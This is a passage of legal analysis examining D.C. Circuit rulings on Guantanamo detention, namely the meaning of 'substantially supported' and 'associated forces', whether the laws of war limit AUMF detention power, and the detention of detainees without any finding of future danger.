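The appeals court interpreted section 1021 at length in the case of Abdulsalam Al-Hela, a Yemeni tribal leader and businessman. In the 1990s he helped a Yemeni security agency deport foreign Arabs who had settled in Yemen after the Soviet war in Afghanistan. He disappeared on a business trip to Cairo in September 2002 and has been at Guantanamo since 2004. In January 2019 Lamberth denied his petition on the ground of support. Ten years earlier, before Brown's ruling and section 1021, Lamberth had refused to accept support as a ground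 for detention.

Lamberth found that Al-Hela had helped known terrorists travel by getting them false identities and travel documents. According to the U.S. government (2021), he also gave logistical support to five actual or aborted attacks in Yemen over about seven months in 2000 and 2001, or was sought out by enemy groups to do so. A request for help suggests that a group trusted him, but it doesn't show that he supported an attack.

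In the D.C. Circuit's *Al Hela v. Trump* (2020), Judge Neomi Rao upheld Al-Hela's detention and rejected each limit he wanted to place on the word "supported".

- **He said that support counts only if it makes someone effectively part of the enemy's forces.** Rao answered that Congress wrote "part of *or* substantially supported", so either is enough.
- **He said that the support must go directly to hostilities.** Rao answered that "including" introduces examples. A notice that bans pets, including dogs, also bans cats.
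- **He said that the supporter must himself be involved in hostilities against coalition partners.** Rao answered that "engaged in hostilities" describes the associated forces and says nothing about the kind of support.
- **He said that support from before September 11 counts only if it was connected with the attacks.** Rao answered that the AUMF also covers those who harboured the attackers, which takes in far more than help with a particular plot.

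Al-Hela also argued that his support was too sporadic and had ended too long before he disappeared. Rao replied that this depends on the facts. Sixteen months had passed since his last known support, and nothing he did in that time suggested he had abandoned the relationship. She contrasted him with a detainee in an earlier case, whom al-Qaeda had tortured as a suspected spy.

Rao is right about "or", because if every supporter also had to be a member, "substantially supported" would add nothing to the statute. Her reading of "including" is also the natural one. She is less convincing when she compares the section with the commission acts. She rightly observes that "materially" and "substantially" mean much the same, but other words changed too. The commission acts refer to someone who *purposefully* supported *hostilities*, while section 1021 refers to someone who supported al-Qaeda and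 does not mention purpose. The definition Leon had applied to Al-Bihani also covered support for enemy forces, so the broader wording had a precedent, but Brown's argument from military trials does not extend to it.

The Istanbul forger who sold thirty passports to an al-Qaeda courier is a freelancer, so under *Bensayah* he is probably not part of al-Qaeda. Under the commission acts, he could argue that his purpose was to make money and that he never supported any fighting. Neither argument helps him much under section 1021 as Rao reads it, because he knowingly gave al-Qaeda something very useful, much the same thing that Al-Hela gave. He could still argue that thirty passports were not substantial support, but the court has set no minimum.

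#### What survives of the panel's decision

The full court later vacated the panel's judgment and reheard the case, but only on Al-Hela's claims under the Due Process Clause, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure and against arbitrary detention. The result, in the D.C. Circuit's *Al-Hela v. Biden* (2023), divides the earlier decision into several parts:

- The full court reinstated the panel's judgment on the other claims. Rao's reading of the statute therefore stands: support is enough without membership, it may be indirect, and the supporter need not have taken part in hostilities. The full court did not re-examine that reading.
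- The finding that Al-Hela substantially supported al-Qaeda and its associated forces also stands. Every judge rejected his due process challenge to it, though the dissenters did so because they thought the clause did not protect him at all.
- The panel's ruling that the clause does not apply to foreigners at Guantanamo does not stand. The full court assumed for the sake of argument that it might apply and held that Al-Hela had received a fair procedure anyway.
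- The full court left open whether the government may keep holding him. In June 2021 the Periodic Review Board, the panel of officials that reviews whether detainees are still a threat, found his detention no longer necessary. The judges sent the effect of that finding back to the trial court, without saying what they thought the answer should be.

### What makes a force an associated one

Al-Hela's case also depended on which groups he had helped. Lamberth found that he had supported al-Qaeda and two organizations that the government classed as associated forces, Egyptian Islamic Jihad and the Aden-Abyan Islamic Army.

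The fullest definition of "associated forces" comes from *Hamlily*, where Bates interpreted the term to mean co-belligerents. In a war between states, a co-belligerent is a country that is a full party to the war and fights in association with another party. A neutral state must stay out of the fighting and treat both sides impartially, and it becomes a co-belligerent only by breaking those duties. Bates gave the example of Vichy France, a German ally that the United States fought in the Second World War.

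He saw no reason not to apply the same principle to armed groups. But he required an "actual association in the current conflict" with al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and said that sharing a philosophy, or even a common purpose, with al-Qaeda is not enough. For example, a group that admires bin Laden and fights its own government for its own reasons is not an associated force unless it also joins al-Qaeda's war.

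Eight months later Brown refused to apply co-belligerency to the 55th Arab Brigade. Al-Bihani had argued that the brigade never got the chance to declare itself neutral in the war between the United States and the Taliban. Brown answered that only states had ever enjoyed notice of war and a choice of neutrality, and that giving these to an irregular force would be like granting sovereignty to "a local chapter of the Freemasons". *D.C. Circuit Rejected “Co-Belligerency” in Al-Bihani* (Opinio Juris, 2010), which quotes this passage, says that she was absolutely correct and that Bates had been wrong to use the idea against armed groups.

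The two opinions do not strictly contradict each other. Brown refused to give an armed group the rights of a neutral, while Bates used co-belligerency to identify who had joined the fight. A court can adopt the test of fighting alongside the enemy without adopting the rest of the doctrine. But it would then be using the part that exposes a group to attack without the part that lets a group stay out of the war, and neither judge explained why that is fair.

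The D.C. Circuit has since classified several groups without settling on a definition. According to its later summary of *Khan v. Obama* (2011), it held that Hezb-e-Islami Gulbuddin, an Afghan group, was an associated force of the Taliban because it took part in joint recruiting and attacked American troops. The case for classifying Egyptian Islamic Jihad was stronger because its leader was bin Laden's deputy and had signed his 1998 call to kill Americans, and by June 2001 the group appears to have formally joined al-Qaeda.

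The Aden-Abyan Islamic Army is a harder case. It had tried since 1998 to overthrow Yemen's government, and had carried out bombings and kidnapped sixteen Western tourists. By 2001 it had declared support for al-Qaeda's leaders and attacked the United States and its allies. The United States and the United Nations Security Council listed it as affiliated with al-Qaeda. Rao thought this was sufficient, but most of this evidence shows a common enemy and declared sympathy, and Bates had asked for an actual association. Rao cited no joint operation or shared command in her account of the group, though Al-Hela may have been a link between the group and al-Qaeda.

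The government decides which groups are associated forces, and a court reviews the decision only if a detainee brings a case. Stimson and Danilack pointed out in *The Case Law Concerning the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2017) that the Obama administration had treated ISIS as an associated force and that no detainee had yet challenged this in court. They were not sure the courts would agree, and advised the Trump administration not to bring ISIS fighters to Guantanamo until it had a firmer legal basis.

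### Two ways to reach the 55th Arab Brigade

Al-Bihani's acts tied him to the brigade, but the AUMF does not mention it. Brown therefore had to show separately that the United States could use force against the brigade, and she gave two reasons.

The first was association. The brigade had ties to both the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and it fought the Northern Alliance, which Brown counted as a coalition partner of the United States. The brigade can have fought a coalition partner for only a few weeks, because it was fighting a civil war until the United States joined in, and it retreated from the front in October 2001. That is still long enough if the question is whether the brigade was on the enemy's side once the United States entered the war.

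The second was harbouring. The Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda, which carried out the September 11 attacks. The brigade helped keep the Taliban in power, and the "actual and foreseeable result" was that al-Qaeda kept its safe haven. Brown concluded that the brigade had itself harboured al-Qaeda, so the government could detain the brigade's members and supporters.

Brown's reading stretches the word "harbour". To harbour someone normally means to give him shelter, and the brigade had no territory to offer. If helping a host stay in power is enough, a foreign charity that paid Taliban policemen in 2000 also harboured al-Qaeda, even if it had never heard of bin Laden. Williams agreed with Brown on the result and also called the brigade an organization that harboured al-Qaeda, but he gave a better reason for letting the President attack it, one that does not depend on treating a front-line unit as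 a host. In his view, Congress had authorized a campaign to remove the Taliban from power, and that campaign naturally included attacks on the forces helping the Taliban.

The choice between the two arguments matters after the fighting ends. An association can end if one group leaves the war, but a later peace cannot change whether a group harboured al-Qaeda before September 11.

### The detainee whose group made peace

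Asadullah Haroon Gul, an Afghan, grew up in a refugee camp run by Hezb-e-Islami Gulbuddin, the group from *Khan*, and later joined it. He was one of the group's commanders in Nangarhar province when Afghan government forces captured him in 2007. Lawfare's *Gul v. Biden* recounts the case that followed.

Gul filed for habeas in 2016, at first denying that he belonged to any such group. The same year, Hezb-e-Islami Gulbuddin signed a peace agreement with the Afghan government. In 2018 Gul also argued that, even if he had been a member of Hezb-e-Islami Gulbuddin, his membership no longer justified holding him. The Justice Department stopped relying on that membership the same year and argued instead that he was functionally a member of al-Qaeda, or at least a substantial supporter of it.

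The evidence of Gul's ties to al-Qaeda was considerable. Between 2001 and 2003, his leader, Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, sent him and eleven other members of their group to Tora Bora to help bin Laden escape. Gul also helped al-Qaeda operatives enter Nangarhar and carried their letters and money for about a year. He delivered medicine and funds for Hadi al-Iraqi, al-Qaeda's chief of military operations. By his own account, the relationship deteriorated around 2004, and he had little contact with al-Qaeda in the year before his capture.

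In October 2021 Judge Amit Mehta granted Gul's petition, the first such victory for a Guantanamo detainee in many years. He accepted the government's evidence over Gul's objections that it was unreliable. Because the appeals court had never defined "associated force", he used Bates's definition. Mehta found that the United States had been at peace with Hezb-e-Islami Gulbuddin since 2016 and that Gul had acted only as a member of that group.

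Mehta had to consider for whom Gul was acting as well as what he did. An associated force is by definition a group that fights beside al-Qaeda or the Taliban, and its members will often carry messages and do favours for their allies. If those favours made each of them part of al-Qaeda, a peace agreement with their own group would free almost nobody. By helping bin Laden escape, Gul did far more for al-Qaeda than Al-Bihani did for the brigade by cooking, but Hekmatyar's orders were evidence that Gul was acting for Hezb-e-Islami Gulbuddin.

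The government's claim of support is harder to answer. Rao had held the year before that a man can be detainable for supporting al-Qaeda without belonging to it, and carrying its money for a year looks like support. The timing may help distinguish the cases, since most of Gul's help ended about three years before his capture, while Al-Hela's ended sixteen months before he disappeared. If it does not, the result is odd. A taxi driver who belonged to no group but carried the same letters and money for al-Iraqi could not benefit from any peace agreement, so he might remain detainable as a supporter, while a commander who did the same work goes free.

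A label that depends on the group can also stop applying to a man who has not changed. Gul was being held at Guantanamo when Hekmatyar's representatives made peace, and he was presumably just as dangerous the next day. But if his group had kept fighting, his membership would have remained a ground for holding him even if he had lost all interest in the war.

Mehta rejected Gul's further argument that he should be released because President Biden had announced the withdrawal from Afghanistan, deferring to the government's view that active hostilities continued. The government transferred Gul to Qatar in June 2022, about six years after his group had made peace, and Qatari officials handed him over to representatives of the Taliban.

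## Whether the laws of war limit the power to detain

Mehta freed Gul using a definition of "associated force" that Bates had taken from the laws of war. Almost twelve years earlier, in *Al-Bihani*, Brown had written that those laws do not limit the President's war powers under the AUMF. If she was right, a detainee cannot win by showing that the laws of war forbid his detention. Most of the appeals court declined to take up her statement, but the three judges who had heard the case kept arguing about it for months.

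### Al-Bihani's arguments and the premise they shared

Al-Bihani's lawyers made three arguments from the laws of war about who may be detained. The first was that he was a civilian. As Brown summarized it, he argued that those laws treat everyone outside a state's official military as a civilian, and let an army detain a civilian only for a direct hostile act, such as firing a weapon in combat; Al-Bihani had never fired his weapon.

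The next argument, about co-belligerency, was that the 55th Arab Brigade had had no chance to stay neutral. Williams's separate opinion, which Cetient reproduces, adds that the brigade had fought the Northern Alliance, soon to be an American ally, but not the United States. On this argument, if the army could not lawfully attack the brigade in the weeks after September 11, it could not detain the brigade's cook either.

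He also claimed to be a prisoner of war. The government had denied him that status, which in his view broke international law, and a government without "clean hands" could not rely on its power to hold him. (A fourth argument, that his war had already ended, concerned how long he could be held.)

Before taking these one by one, Brown wrote that they all depended on the premise that the laws of war limit the powers Congress granted. She called this premise "mistaken" and gave three reasons:

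1. Congress had not adopted the limit. Brown found no sign in the AUMF, or in the three later statutes on detainees, that Congress wanted the laws of war to act as "extra-textual limiting principles". Nor had Congress made the laws of war as a whole part of American law, which is the law American courts apply.
2. Congress could go further than the laws of war allow. Even if an earlier Congress had written them into American law, a later one could authorize the President to exceed them.
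3. The laws of war are not a fixed code. Their application is "contestable and fluid", and there is no precise formula for deciding when a practice among states has become a binding custom.

The second reason is correct, but Congress's power to authorize a breach does not show that it did so in 2001. The third is a good reason for judges to be careful with unclear rules, but it does not justify disregarding clear ones, such as the Third Geneva Convention's requirement that prisoners be sent home without delay after active hostilities end. So Brown's argument depends mainly on her first reason, that Congress never adopted the limit.

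She then answered the arguments separately. On civilian status and neutrality, she relied on the Military Commissions Acts and on the fact that the brigade was not a state. On prisoner-of-war status, she found nothing in any statute that made the power to detain depend on classifying prisoners correctly. The 2006 act also stops detainees from invoking the Geneva Conventions as a source of rights. Al-Bihani had cited part of Justice David Souter's opinion in *Hamdi*, but Souter had acknowledged that a majority of the Court did not support that part.

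### What the Supreme Court had done in *Hamdi*

Brown accepted that the laws of war are "helpful to courts" in identifying the general set of powers the AUMF covers. She had to accept at least that much, because O'Connor had used them this way in *Hamdi*. But O'Connor had also used them to answer Hamdi's fear of being held forever. She read the AUMF to allow detention for the length of the conflict, and wrote that this reading was "based on longstanding law-of-war principles".

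Williams therefore found Brown's passage "hard to square" with *Hamdi*. Souter wanted to give the laws of war a larger role than O'Connor did. According to Lawfare, he concluded, in an opinion Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined, that the government could not use the AUMF to override an earlier statute restricting detention while failing to follow the laws of war. Counting the four votes for O'Connor's opinion, six of the nine justices gave those laws some part in deciding what the AUMF permits.

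Williams also complained that the passage was unnecessary and "divorced from application to any particular argument", and that it went further than anything the government had argued. Lawfare's *Reflections on Al-Bihani* calls the panel's conclusion surprising because the trial judges had assumed that the laws of war were relevant, the Obama administration had argued that they were, and many people thought O'Connor had already said so.

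### The order of 31 August 2010

Al-Bihani asked for a rehearing en banc, and the court refused on 31 August 2010. The seven active judges who had not sat on the panel explained in one sentence that they would not rehear the case to decide the role of the laws of war, because the panel's discussion of it was "not necessary to the disposition of the merits". The three panel members wrote another 110 pages, 87 of them by Kavanaugh.

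#### Kavanaugh's two questions

Kavanaugh concluded that international law is not automatically part of American law, and that the AUMF does not incorporate it as a limit that judges can enforce.

On the first question, Kavanaugh reasoned that American courts enforce statutes, regulations that a statute authorizes, and "self-executing" treaties, which become American law once the United States ratifies them. They do not directly enforce other treaties or customary international law. Judges once treated international custom as part of a general common law that federal courts could discover. In *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), the Supreme Court ruled that no such general law exists, and Kavanaugh concluded that courts can now enforce custom only if an act of Congress or a self-executing treaty incorporates it.

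Kavanaugh concluded that courts could not enforce the Geneva Conventions of 1949 because of their wording. The states that signed them "undertake to respect" the conventions. In 2008 the Supreme Court had decided that a similar phrase in the United Nations Charter, "undertakes to comply", promised future action by governments and did not give courts a rule to apply. Kavanaugh added that the Military Commissions Act of 2006 would have ended any right to use the conventions in a habeas case anyway.

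In answering the second question, Kavanaugh relied on the fact that the AUMF contains no words adopting international law. Congress often says so when it wants to adopt international law. It punishes "piracy as defined by the law of nations", for instance, and lets the President detain foreign ships in American ports when the law of nations permits. In the debates before the AUMF vote, members spoke of the Constitution and American statutes as limits on the President. Kavanaugh discussed one exception, Representative Eva Clayton, who expected the President to act "in accordance with international laws". He took her to be describing how Congress would work with the President later, and found no suggestion that courts would enforce the expectation.

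The AUMF does not mention detention either, which weakens the argument from its silence about the laws of war. Kavanaugh inferred the power to detain from history, since American presidents have always captured and held the enemy in wartime. His inference is sound, but it shows that judges cannot interpret this statute from its words alone.

#### The *Charming Betsy* canon

Al-Bihani had a fallback argument that did not depend on the laws of war being American law. Under the *Charming Betsy* canon, from an 1804 Supreme Court case, a court that can fairly read a statute in two ways should choose the reading that does not conflict with international law. If the AUMF is unclear about who may be held, a judge applying the canon would read it to cover only people whom the laws of war allow an army to hold.

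Kavanaugh gave three reasons for not applying the canon, each narrower than the one before, so that a reader who rejected one could still accept the next:

1. After *Erie*, courts should not use the canon to fit statutes to customs and treaties that are not American law. Since 1938, he wrote, the Supreme Court had relied on it only to support the presumption that American statutes do not apply abroad.
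2. Even if courts may sometimes use the canon in this way, they should not use it against the executive. The President has the authority to interpret unclear statutes within reason, and can decide how much weight to give international law when he does so.
3. Even if courts may sometimes use it against the executive, they should not use it to narrow an authorization of war. No court had ever done so, and judges traditionally leave the President wide discretion in military affairs.

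The first reason would leave the *Charming Betsy* canon with almost no use. When a treaty or custom is already American law, courts protect it by separately presuming that Congress does not repeal its own laws by accident. The canon matters only when the international rule is not American law, and in those cases Kavanaugh would confine it to questions about applying statutes abroad. He accepted this result, but it is a large change to a rule two centuries old, and *Erie* does not clearly require it. A judge can assume that Congress did not mean to break a treaty without treating the treaty as American law, because the assumption is a guess about what Congress intended.

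The second reason is better. The canon is meant partly to keep judges from starting a foreign dispute that neither Congress nor the President foresaw. If the President has knowingly chosen to act, he has presumably considered the consequences abroad. But this reasoning has less force when the President says he wants to follow the laws of war, as the Obama administration did.

The third is the hardest to answer, because judges know least about war and their mistakes there do the most harm. Kavanaugh gave the example of American drone strikes. In March 2010 Koh had defended them as lawful, and two months later a United Nations expert, Philip Alston, questioned whether the United States was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda outside Afghanistan and Iraq. A judge who applied the canon would have to decide between them. Detention is easier for a court to assess than drone strikes, however. The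 prisoner is at Guantanamo, no one has to decide in minutes, and since *Boumediene* judges have had to rule on whether the detention is lawful, whatever sources they use.

Brown had two further objections. She thought that "necessary and appropriate force" was broad rather than unclear, so the canon did not apply. To support this reading, she cited a 2005 Security Council resolution that calls for measures "necessary and appropriate and in accordance with" international law. If the first half already implied the second, the drafters would not have needed to add it. This is only modest evidence, since drafters of resolutions often repeat themselves. She also pointed out that a court does not breach international law by declining to impose limits on the President, who can still choose to obey them.

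#### Enforcing a rule and reading a statute

Williams thought Kavanaugh had conflated two uses of international law. A court can enforce international law against the President as if Congress had passed it, or it can consult international law to determine what Congress meant by a statute it did pass. Williams was willing to assume that the first use is improper and defended only the second.

He argued that the meaning of a word is a question of fact about how people in the relevant community use it. Judges answer that question with dictionaries, the records of Congress and the wording of other laws. War is usually international, so people use its vocabulary in international discussion, which includes international law. He found it improbable that a Congress authorizing "appropriate" force had in mind methods "clearly and unequivocally condemned by international law", and listed four twentieth-century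 massacres as examples, from Nanking to My Lai.

Kavanaugh agreed that Congress had not authorized massacres, but thought American law already prohibited them. Congress has made torture, genocide and war crimes punishable, and the Army convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murder for My Lai under American military law. His answer works for atrocities but much less well for detention, because American statutes in 2001 gave far less guidance on which members of an irregular force an army may hold, or for how long. Williams noted that O'Connor had turned to the laws of war on these questions.

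Williams also accused Kavanaugh of using international law as a "one-way ratchet". Kavanaugh accepted that the laws of war could help to show that the AUMF includes a power to detain, although Congress never mentioned one, but he would not use them to determine the limits of that power. Williams called this illogical and quoted Bradley and Goldsmith, the professors on whose work Walton had relied. They had written that if the laws of war can inform the powers Congress granted, "they logically can inform the boundaries of such powers".

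Kavanaugh's position is consistent. He thought Congress must have meant to authorize at least what the laws of war permit, which sets a minimum for the President's power without setting a maximum. But this is an odd way to read the word "appropriate". If a hospital authorizes a surgeon to take "all necessary and appropriate measures" for a patient, we can infer from ordinary surgical practice that this includes giving an anaesthetic, though nobody mentioned one. It would be strange to deny that we can also infer from ordinary practice which measures would be inappropriate.

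Kavanaugh could reply that Congress would still expect the President to decide the doubtful cases, and Williams largely agreed. Williams would give the President's reading of the AUMF "great weight" and rule out only conduct beyond the "clearly established meaning" of its words. He also warned judges against turning disputed propositions of international law into firm limits. His proposal has so many restrictions that it is hard to see how it would make judges "supervisors of the battlefield", as Brown charged. In practice, Williams and Kavanaugh differ on a small group of cases in which the laws of war are clear and the President has not followed them.

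#### The government's own position

In its response to the rehearing petition, which Williams quotes, the government told the court that the statements in Brown's passage did not "properly reflect the state of the law". In a speech that March, Koh had said the administration interpreted its detention authority "as informed by the laws of war", both in its internal decisions and in court. The government nonetheless opposed a rehearing, because Al-Bihani would lose either way.

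Brown thought this conceded Al-Bihani's point. Kavanaugh was less sure that the government meant it. In a footnote to its brief, the government had asked courts to give "substantial deference" to the political branches wherever the laws of war were unclear or fitted the conflict badly. Those conditions could apply to nearly every question in a war against al-Qaeda, and he called the result a "Potemkin *Charming Betsy*". He added that if the executive believed a detention violated international law, it could release the detainee.

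Williams and Kavanaugh also disagreed about whether the government's view deserved any deference. Williams thought it deserved weight because it was an interpretation of the AUMF by the official who carries the statute out. Kavanaugh saw it as a view about how judges should interpret statutes, which is for judges to decide. He would therefore defer to the President on almost every question about the war, but not when the President says his own power is limited. He explained that one President's concession binds the next once a court has turned it into precedent. This is a real danger, but granting a power the government has disclaimed is also dangerous, because a later President may want to use it.

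The government's choice of arguments also made the interpretation of the AUMF more important. Kavanaugh believed that the Constitution lets the President detain foreign enemies abroad without a statute, and that courts cannot enforce international law as a limit on this power. But he acknowledged that the administration no longer relied on this power at Guantanamo, so a detainee whom the AUMF did not cover would go free.

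### Holding or dictum

If the passage in *Al-Bihani* is a holding and not dictum, it binds the trial judges in Washington and later panels of the appeals court. Williams called it dictum in January, and the seven judges seemed to agree in August without using the word.

Brown answered, quoting a 1924 Supreme Court decision, that when a court decides a case on two grounds, either of which would be enough, both bind. The seven judges' reason is weak under this rule, because neither ground is necessary if the court could have reached the same result on the other. The panel's discussion can therefore be "not necessary" to the result and still be part of the holding.

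Whether Brown's rule applies depends on how the panel handled each argument. On co-belligerency, it held that international law did not limit the power to detain "in this instance", and then that Al-Bihani would lose even if it did, because the brigade was not a state. Those are alternative grounds of the kind Brown described. On prisoner-of-war status, the panel relied on the absence of any American authority for his theory and on the bar in the 2006 act. It did not argue that he would lose under the laws of war themselves, so its view of their place in American law helped decide the argument. The passage is close to unnecessary only on civilian status, since Brown treated the commission acts as deciding the matter, and a statute can override international law even if the AUMF alone would not.

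The passage is better read as an alternative holding on detention. But Brown wrote about the President's "war powers" as a whole, and nobody in the case had raised air strikes or the treatment of prisoners, so the statement is dictum on those subjects.

The seven judges' statement limits the passage in practice more than in law. A refusal to rehear a case does not overrule the panel, and judges who join a statement explaining their refusal have not decided the question. Still, seven of the nine active judges had called the discussion unnecessary, and a lawyer could fairly expect them to be receptive to arguments that the passage was not binding. Courts elsewhere were already free to ignore the passage. According to Go Syfert's *Al-Bihani v. Obama, 619 F.3d 1 (D.C. Cir. 2010)*, a list of later citations, the federal appeals court in New York quoted it in *Hedges v. Obama* (2013) alongside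 Williams's complaint that it went further than the government had.

### What the limit would have changed for a brigade cook

Applying the laws of war might have changed very little for Al-Bihani himself. The rule most favourable to him comes from 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross on which people around an armed group a soldier may attack. Under the guidance, someone is a member of the group's armed forces only if he has a "continuous combat function", meaning that his lasting role in the group is to take a direct part in hostilities. Recruiters, financiers and others who support the group without such a role remain civilians, even if they accompany it all the time. An enemy may attack them only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

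A man who only cooks for a brigade has no continuous combat function. The concept is therefore much narrower than Walton's test, under which a trained and sworn cook was a member, and narrower than the functional test. It also treats the two sides of a war differently, because an enlisted soldier who cooks for a state's army is a lawful target, while a cook who does the same work for an armed group is not.

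Al-Bihani's case is less clear than the bare example because the brigade had given him a weapon. Under the guidance, a person has a combat function even before his first hostile act if a group has recruited, trained and equipped him to fight for it continuously. A judge applying the guidance would want to know why the brigade armed Al-Bihani and whether he had trained at the two al-Qaeda camps, a question the appeals court had left open.

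A more basic difficulty with using this notion to free him is that the Red Cross wrote it for targeting, and stated in the guidance that its conclusions were not meant to settle the status or rights of people in detention. It makes sense to define the class of people an army may shoot more narrowly than the class it may hold, because a soldier who mistakes a cook for a fighter may kill him, while an army that wrongly detains a cook can correct the mistake.

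The laws of war let armies hold civilians who have not fought. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in wars between states, an occupying power may intern a civilian for "imperative reasons of security". It must let him appeal and must review his case periodically, if possible every six months. Al-Bihani was therefore wrong to claim that an army can detain a civilian only for a direct hostile act. But to intern a civilian, an army needs a security reason that applies to him and must keep checking that the reason still holds, while detention based on membership in the brigade required neither.

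Even Al-Bihani's description of himself as a contractor might have hurt his case. The Third Geneva Convention gives prisoner-of-war status to some civilians, including supply contractors, who accompany an army with its authorization but don't belong to it. A person can therefore claim both civilian and prisoner-of-war status, as he did. But an army may hold prisoners of war until active hostilities end, even if they never fought. If the convention had covered Al-Bihani as a contractor, it would have entitled him to better treatment at Guantanamo, but not to release while hostilities continued.

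All of these treaty rules govern wars between states. A court that accepted the laws of war as a limit would still have had to decide which war Al-Bihani was in and borrow rules for it, as Walton and Bates did. Brown was right that this is uncertain. The uncertainty would sometimes have helped detainees and sometimes the government.

### Section 1021 and the Army's own rule

Brown and Kavanaugh had both relied on the fact that the AUMF does not mention the laws of war. In December 2011 Congress did mention them in section 1021, the provision on members and supporters, which affirms that the armed forces may detain the people it covers "pending disposition under the law of war". The section then lists the possible dispositions, beginning with "detention under the law of war" until the end of hostilities.

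By the standard Kavanaugh had set out the year before, this is a strong argument that the laws of war now limit the power to detain. He had listed statutes in which Congress adopts international law merely by referring to it. One was the article of the military code that preserves military commissions under the "law of war", a phrase the Supreme Court had treated in 2006 as a condition the President must meet. It would be difficult to explain why the same phrase limits his power to try prisoners but not his power to detain them.

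But Congress also wrote that nothing in the section is intended to "limit or expand the authority of the President" or the scope of the AUMF. Reading section 1021 to impose the laws of war would limit the President's authority if they did not already limit the AUMF before 2011, and reading it to remove them would expand his authority if they did. A judge must therefore still decide what Congress meant in 2001, which is the question that divided the panel. The government can also argue that "detention under the law of war" merely describes a kind of detention, one without criminal charge.

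In *Al Warafi v. Obama* (2013), the appeals court held that a detainee may invoke Army Regulation 190-8 in a habeas case, to the extent that the regulation explicitly entitles him to release. Mukhtar Al Warafi, a Yemeni whom the trial judge had found to be part of the Taliban, argued that he had served it as a medic. Under the First Geneva Convention, an army that captures permanent medical staff may keep them only as long as other prisoners need their care. The 2006 act prevented Al Warafi from relying on the convention directly, but the Army had written the rule into its regulation. Kavanaugh had named that regulation in 2010 as an example of international law that had become American law.

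This gives detainees a limit that judges will enforce, but the executive could weaken or remove it by amending its own regulations. The limit also covers some members of enemy forces. Walton had excluded an al-Qaeda doctor from membership only if he was outside the chain of command, but under the regulation, a medic who belongs to the enemy's forces and takes their orders may still have to be released.

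Al Warafi still lost. The convention requires permanent medical staff to carry a special identity card and wear an armband with a protective emblem. He had neither, so the court held that he had not shown that he qualified. The requirement is reasonable, because soldiers have to be able to recognize a medic, and a fighter could otherwise claim to be one after his capture. But it is much more formal than the test for membership, under which Brown had been willing to find that Al-Bihani belonged to his brigade without "an official membership card". To prove that he was a medic, Al Warafi needed official identification from a force that was unlikely to have issued any.

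## Membership without a finding of danger

Al Warafi could dispute what he had been in 2001, but the appeals court had already ruled out the most natural argument for a long-held prisoner, that he is no longer dangerous. Awad made that argument in 2010. He had lost a leg and spent about eight years at Guantanamo, and Robertson had denied his petition without finding that he would threaten anyone if released. Sentelle held that Robertson did not need that finding. A detainee's future threat "is not at issue" in a habeas case under the AUMF, because the power to hold him depends on whether hostilities are continuing.

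Sentelle thought that *Al-Bihani* had settled five months earlier that detention doesn't require a finding of danger. Brown's opinion in that case also held that the President and Congress decide when hostilities end. After these two rulings, the main question left for a judge concerns the detainee's past.

No judge set out the whole argument for this in one place, but *Hamdi* and *Al-Bihani* supply most of it:

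1. An army detains enemy fighters to keep them from returning to the fight.
2. While the fighting lasts, a member of the enemy's forces is likely enough to return that the army need not prove it of each man.
3. The functional test, which judges membership from conduct, picks out the members.
4. The fighting lasts until the President or Congress decides that it has ended.

It follows that proof of membership is enough to hold a man until then, whatever he is like now.

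### Who would return to the fight

The first premise comes from O'Connor's opinion in *Hamdi*. According to the Constitutional Rights Foundation's summary, she thought the military had to be able to keep captured fighters off the battlefield, but she ruled out holding someone indefinitely just to interrogate him. The purpose of detention therefore limits the power to detain, at least to some extent. That limit might also seem to rule out holding a man who cannot fight again.

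The laws of war make such an exception. The Third Geneva Convention requires armies to send seriously wounded prisoners home even while the war continues, and the model agreement attached to it lists the loss of a hand or foot as serious enough. An enemy soldier with Awad's injury could have expected to go home early. Awad could not have invoked the convention in court, but it shows that the presumption of danger has limits even for soldiers. The government could rightly reply that a man with one leg is more useful to al-Qaeda than to an infantry regiment, since he can still recruit, raise money or throw a grenade. But that argument depends on what Awad might do, which the court refused to consider.

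The second premise is reasonable for uniformed soldiers, for reasons that have little to do with each soldier's character. A released corporal is still under orders, and his army will rearm him. His captors may hold a hundred thousand men like him and cannot assess them all.

Neither reason applies well to Al-Bihani. His brigade had surrendered, so nobody was going to order him back to work in its kitchen. The military also didn't have too many prisoners to assess. Guantanamo held slightly more than 700 people at its peak, according to Just Security's *Al-Alwi and the Unraveling of Detention Authority*, and the military had years to study each of them.

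Brown did give a reason to expect captured Taliban fighters to return to the fight. Al-Bihani argued that his war had ended when the Taliban lost power, and that without a finding of future danger the government had to release him. She replied that the United States would then have to release Taliban fighters, whom she called the new Afghan government's "most likely saboteurs", after every early success. When she wrote, more than 71,000 American and allied troops were still fighting in Afghanistan.

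This is a good argument about Taliban fighters as a group, because in 2010 they had an insurgency to rejoin, but it is a prediction about danger. The court applied that prediction to the whole group and then would not let a member show that it was wrong about him. Legal rules often apply to people who don't fit the reason for them. A speed limit applies to skilled drivers too, because checking each driver's skill would be impractical and driving more slowly is a small burden. In these detention cases, however, it was practical to check whether each man was dangerous, and the burden of not checking was years in prison.

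The third premise adds another source of error. A captor is practically certain that a man in enemy uniform belongs to the enemy's army, but a judge may be only 55 per cent sure that a detainee was part of al-Qaeda. If, to use invented numbers, half of real members of either group would fight if released, and 5 per cent of men held by mistake would too, then the chance is about 50 per cent for the soldier and 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 30 per cent, for the detainee.

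Some people, probably including Judge Silberman, will think 30 per cent is enough to hold someone when the possible harm is a bombing. On that view, the standard is how much risk the public should bear, and the court never discussed what level of risk justifies detention.

The argument also fails to cover supporters, whom the government may hold under section 1021 even if they never joined. A forger who sold passports to al-Qaeda has no unit to return to. He might well sell it more, especially if he did so for years, but that inference depends on what he did and why, rather than on membership.

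### A war that the government decides is over

Al-Bihani argued that the conflict in which he was captured had ended when Afghans set up an interim authority, when the United States recognized it, or when Hamid Karzai won the presidency. Brown rejected all of these dates because it was unclear whether the enemy in that conflict was the Taliban or al-Qaeda, and Al-Bihani did not claim that the conflict with al-Qaeda had ended. More generally, she reasoned that ending a war is a "political decision", so a court should defer to the executive unless Congress has clearly declared the war over.

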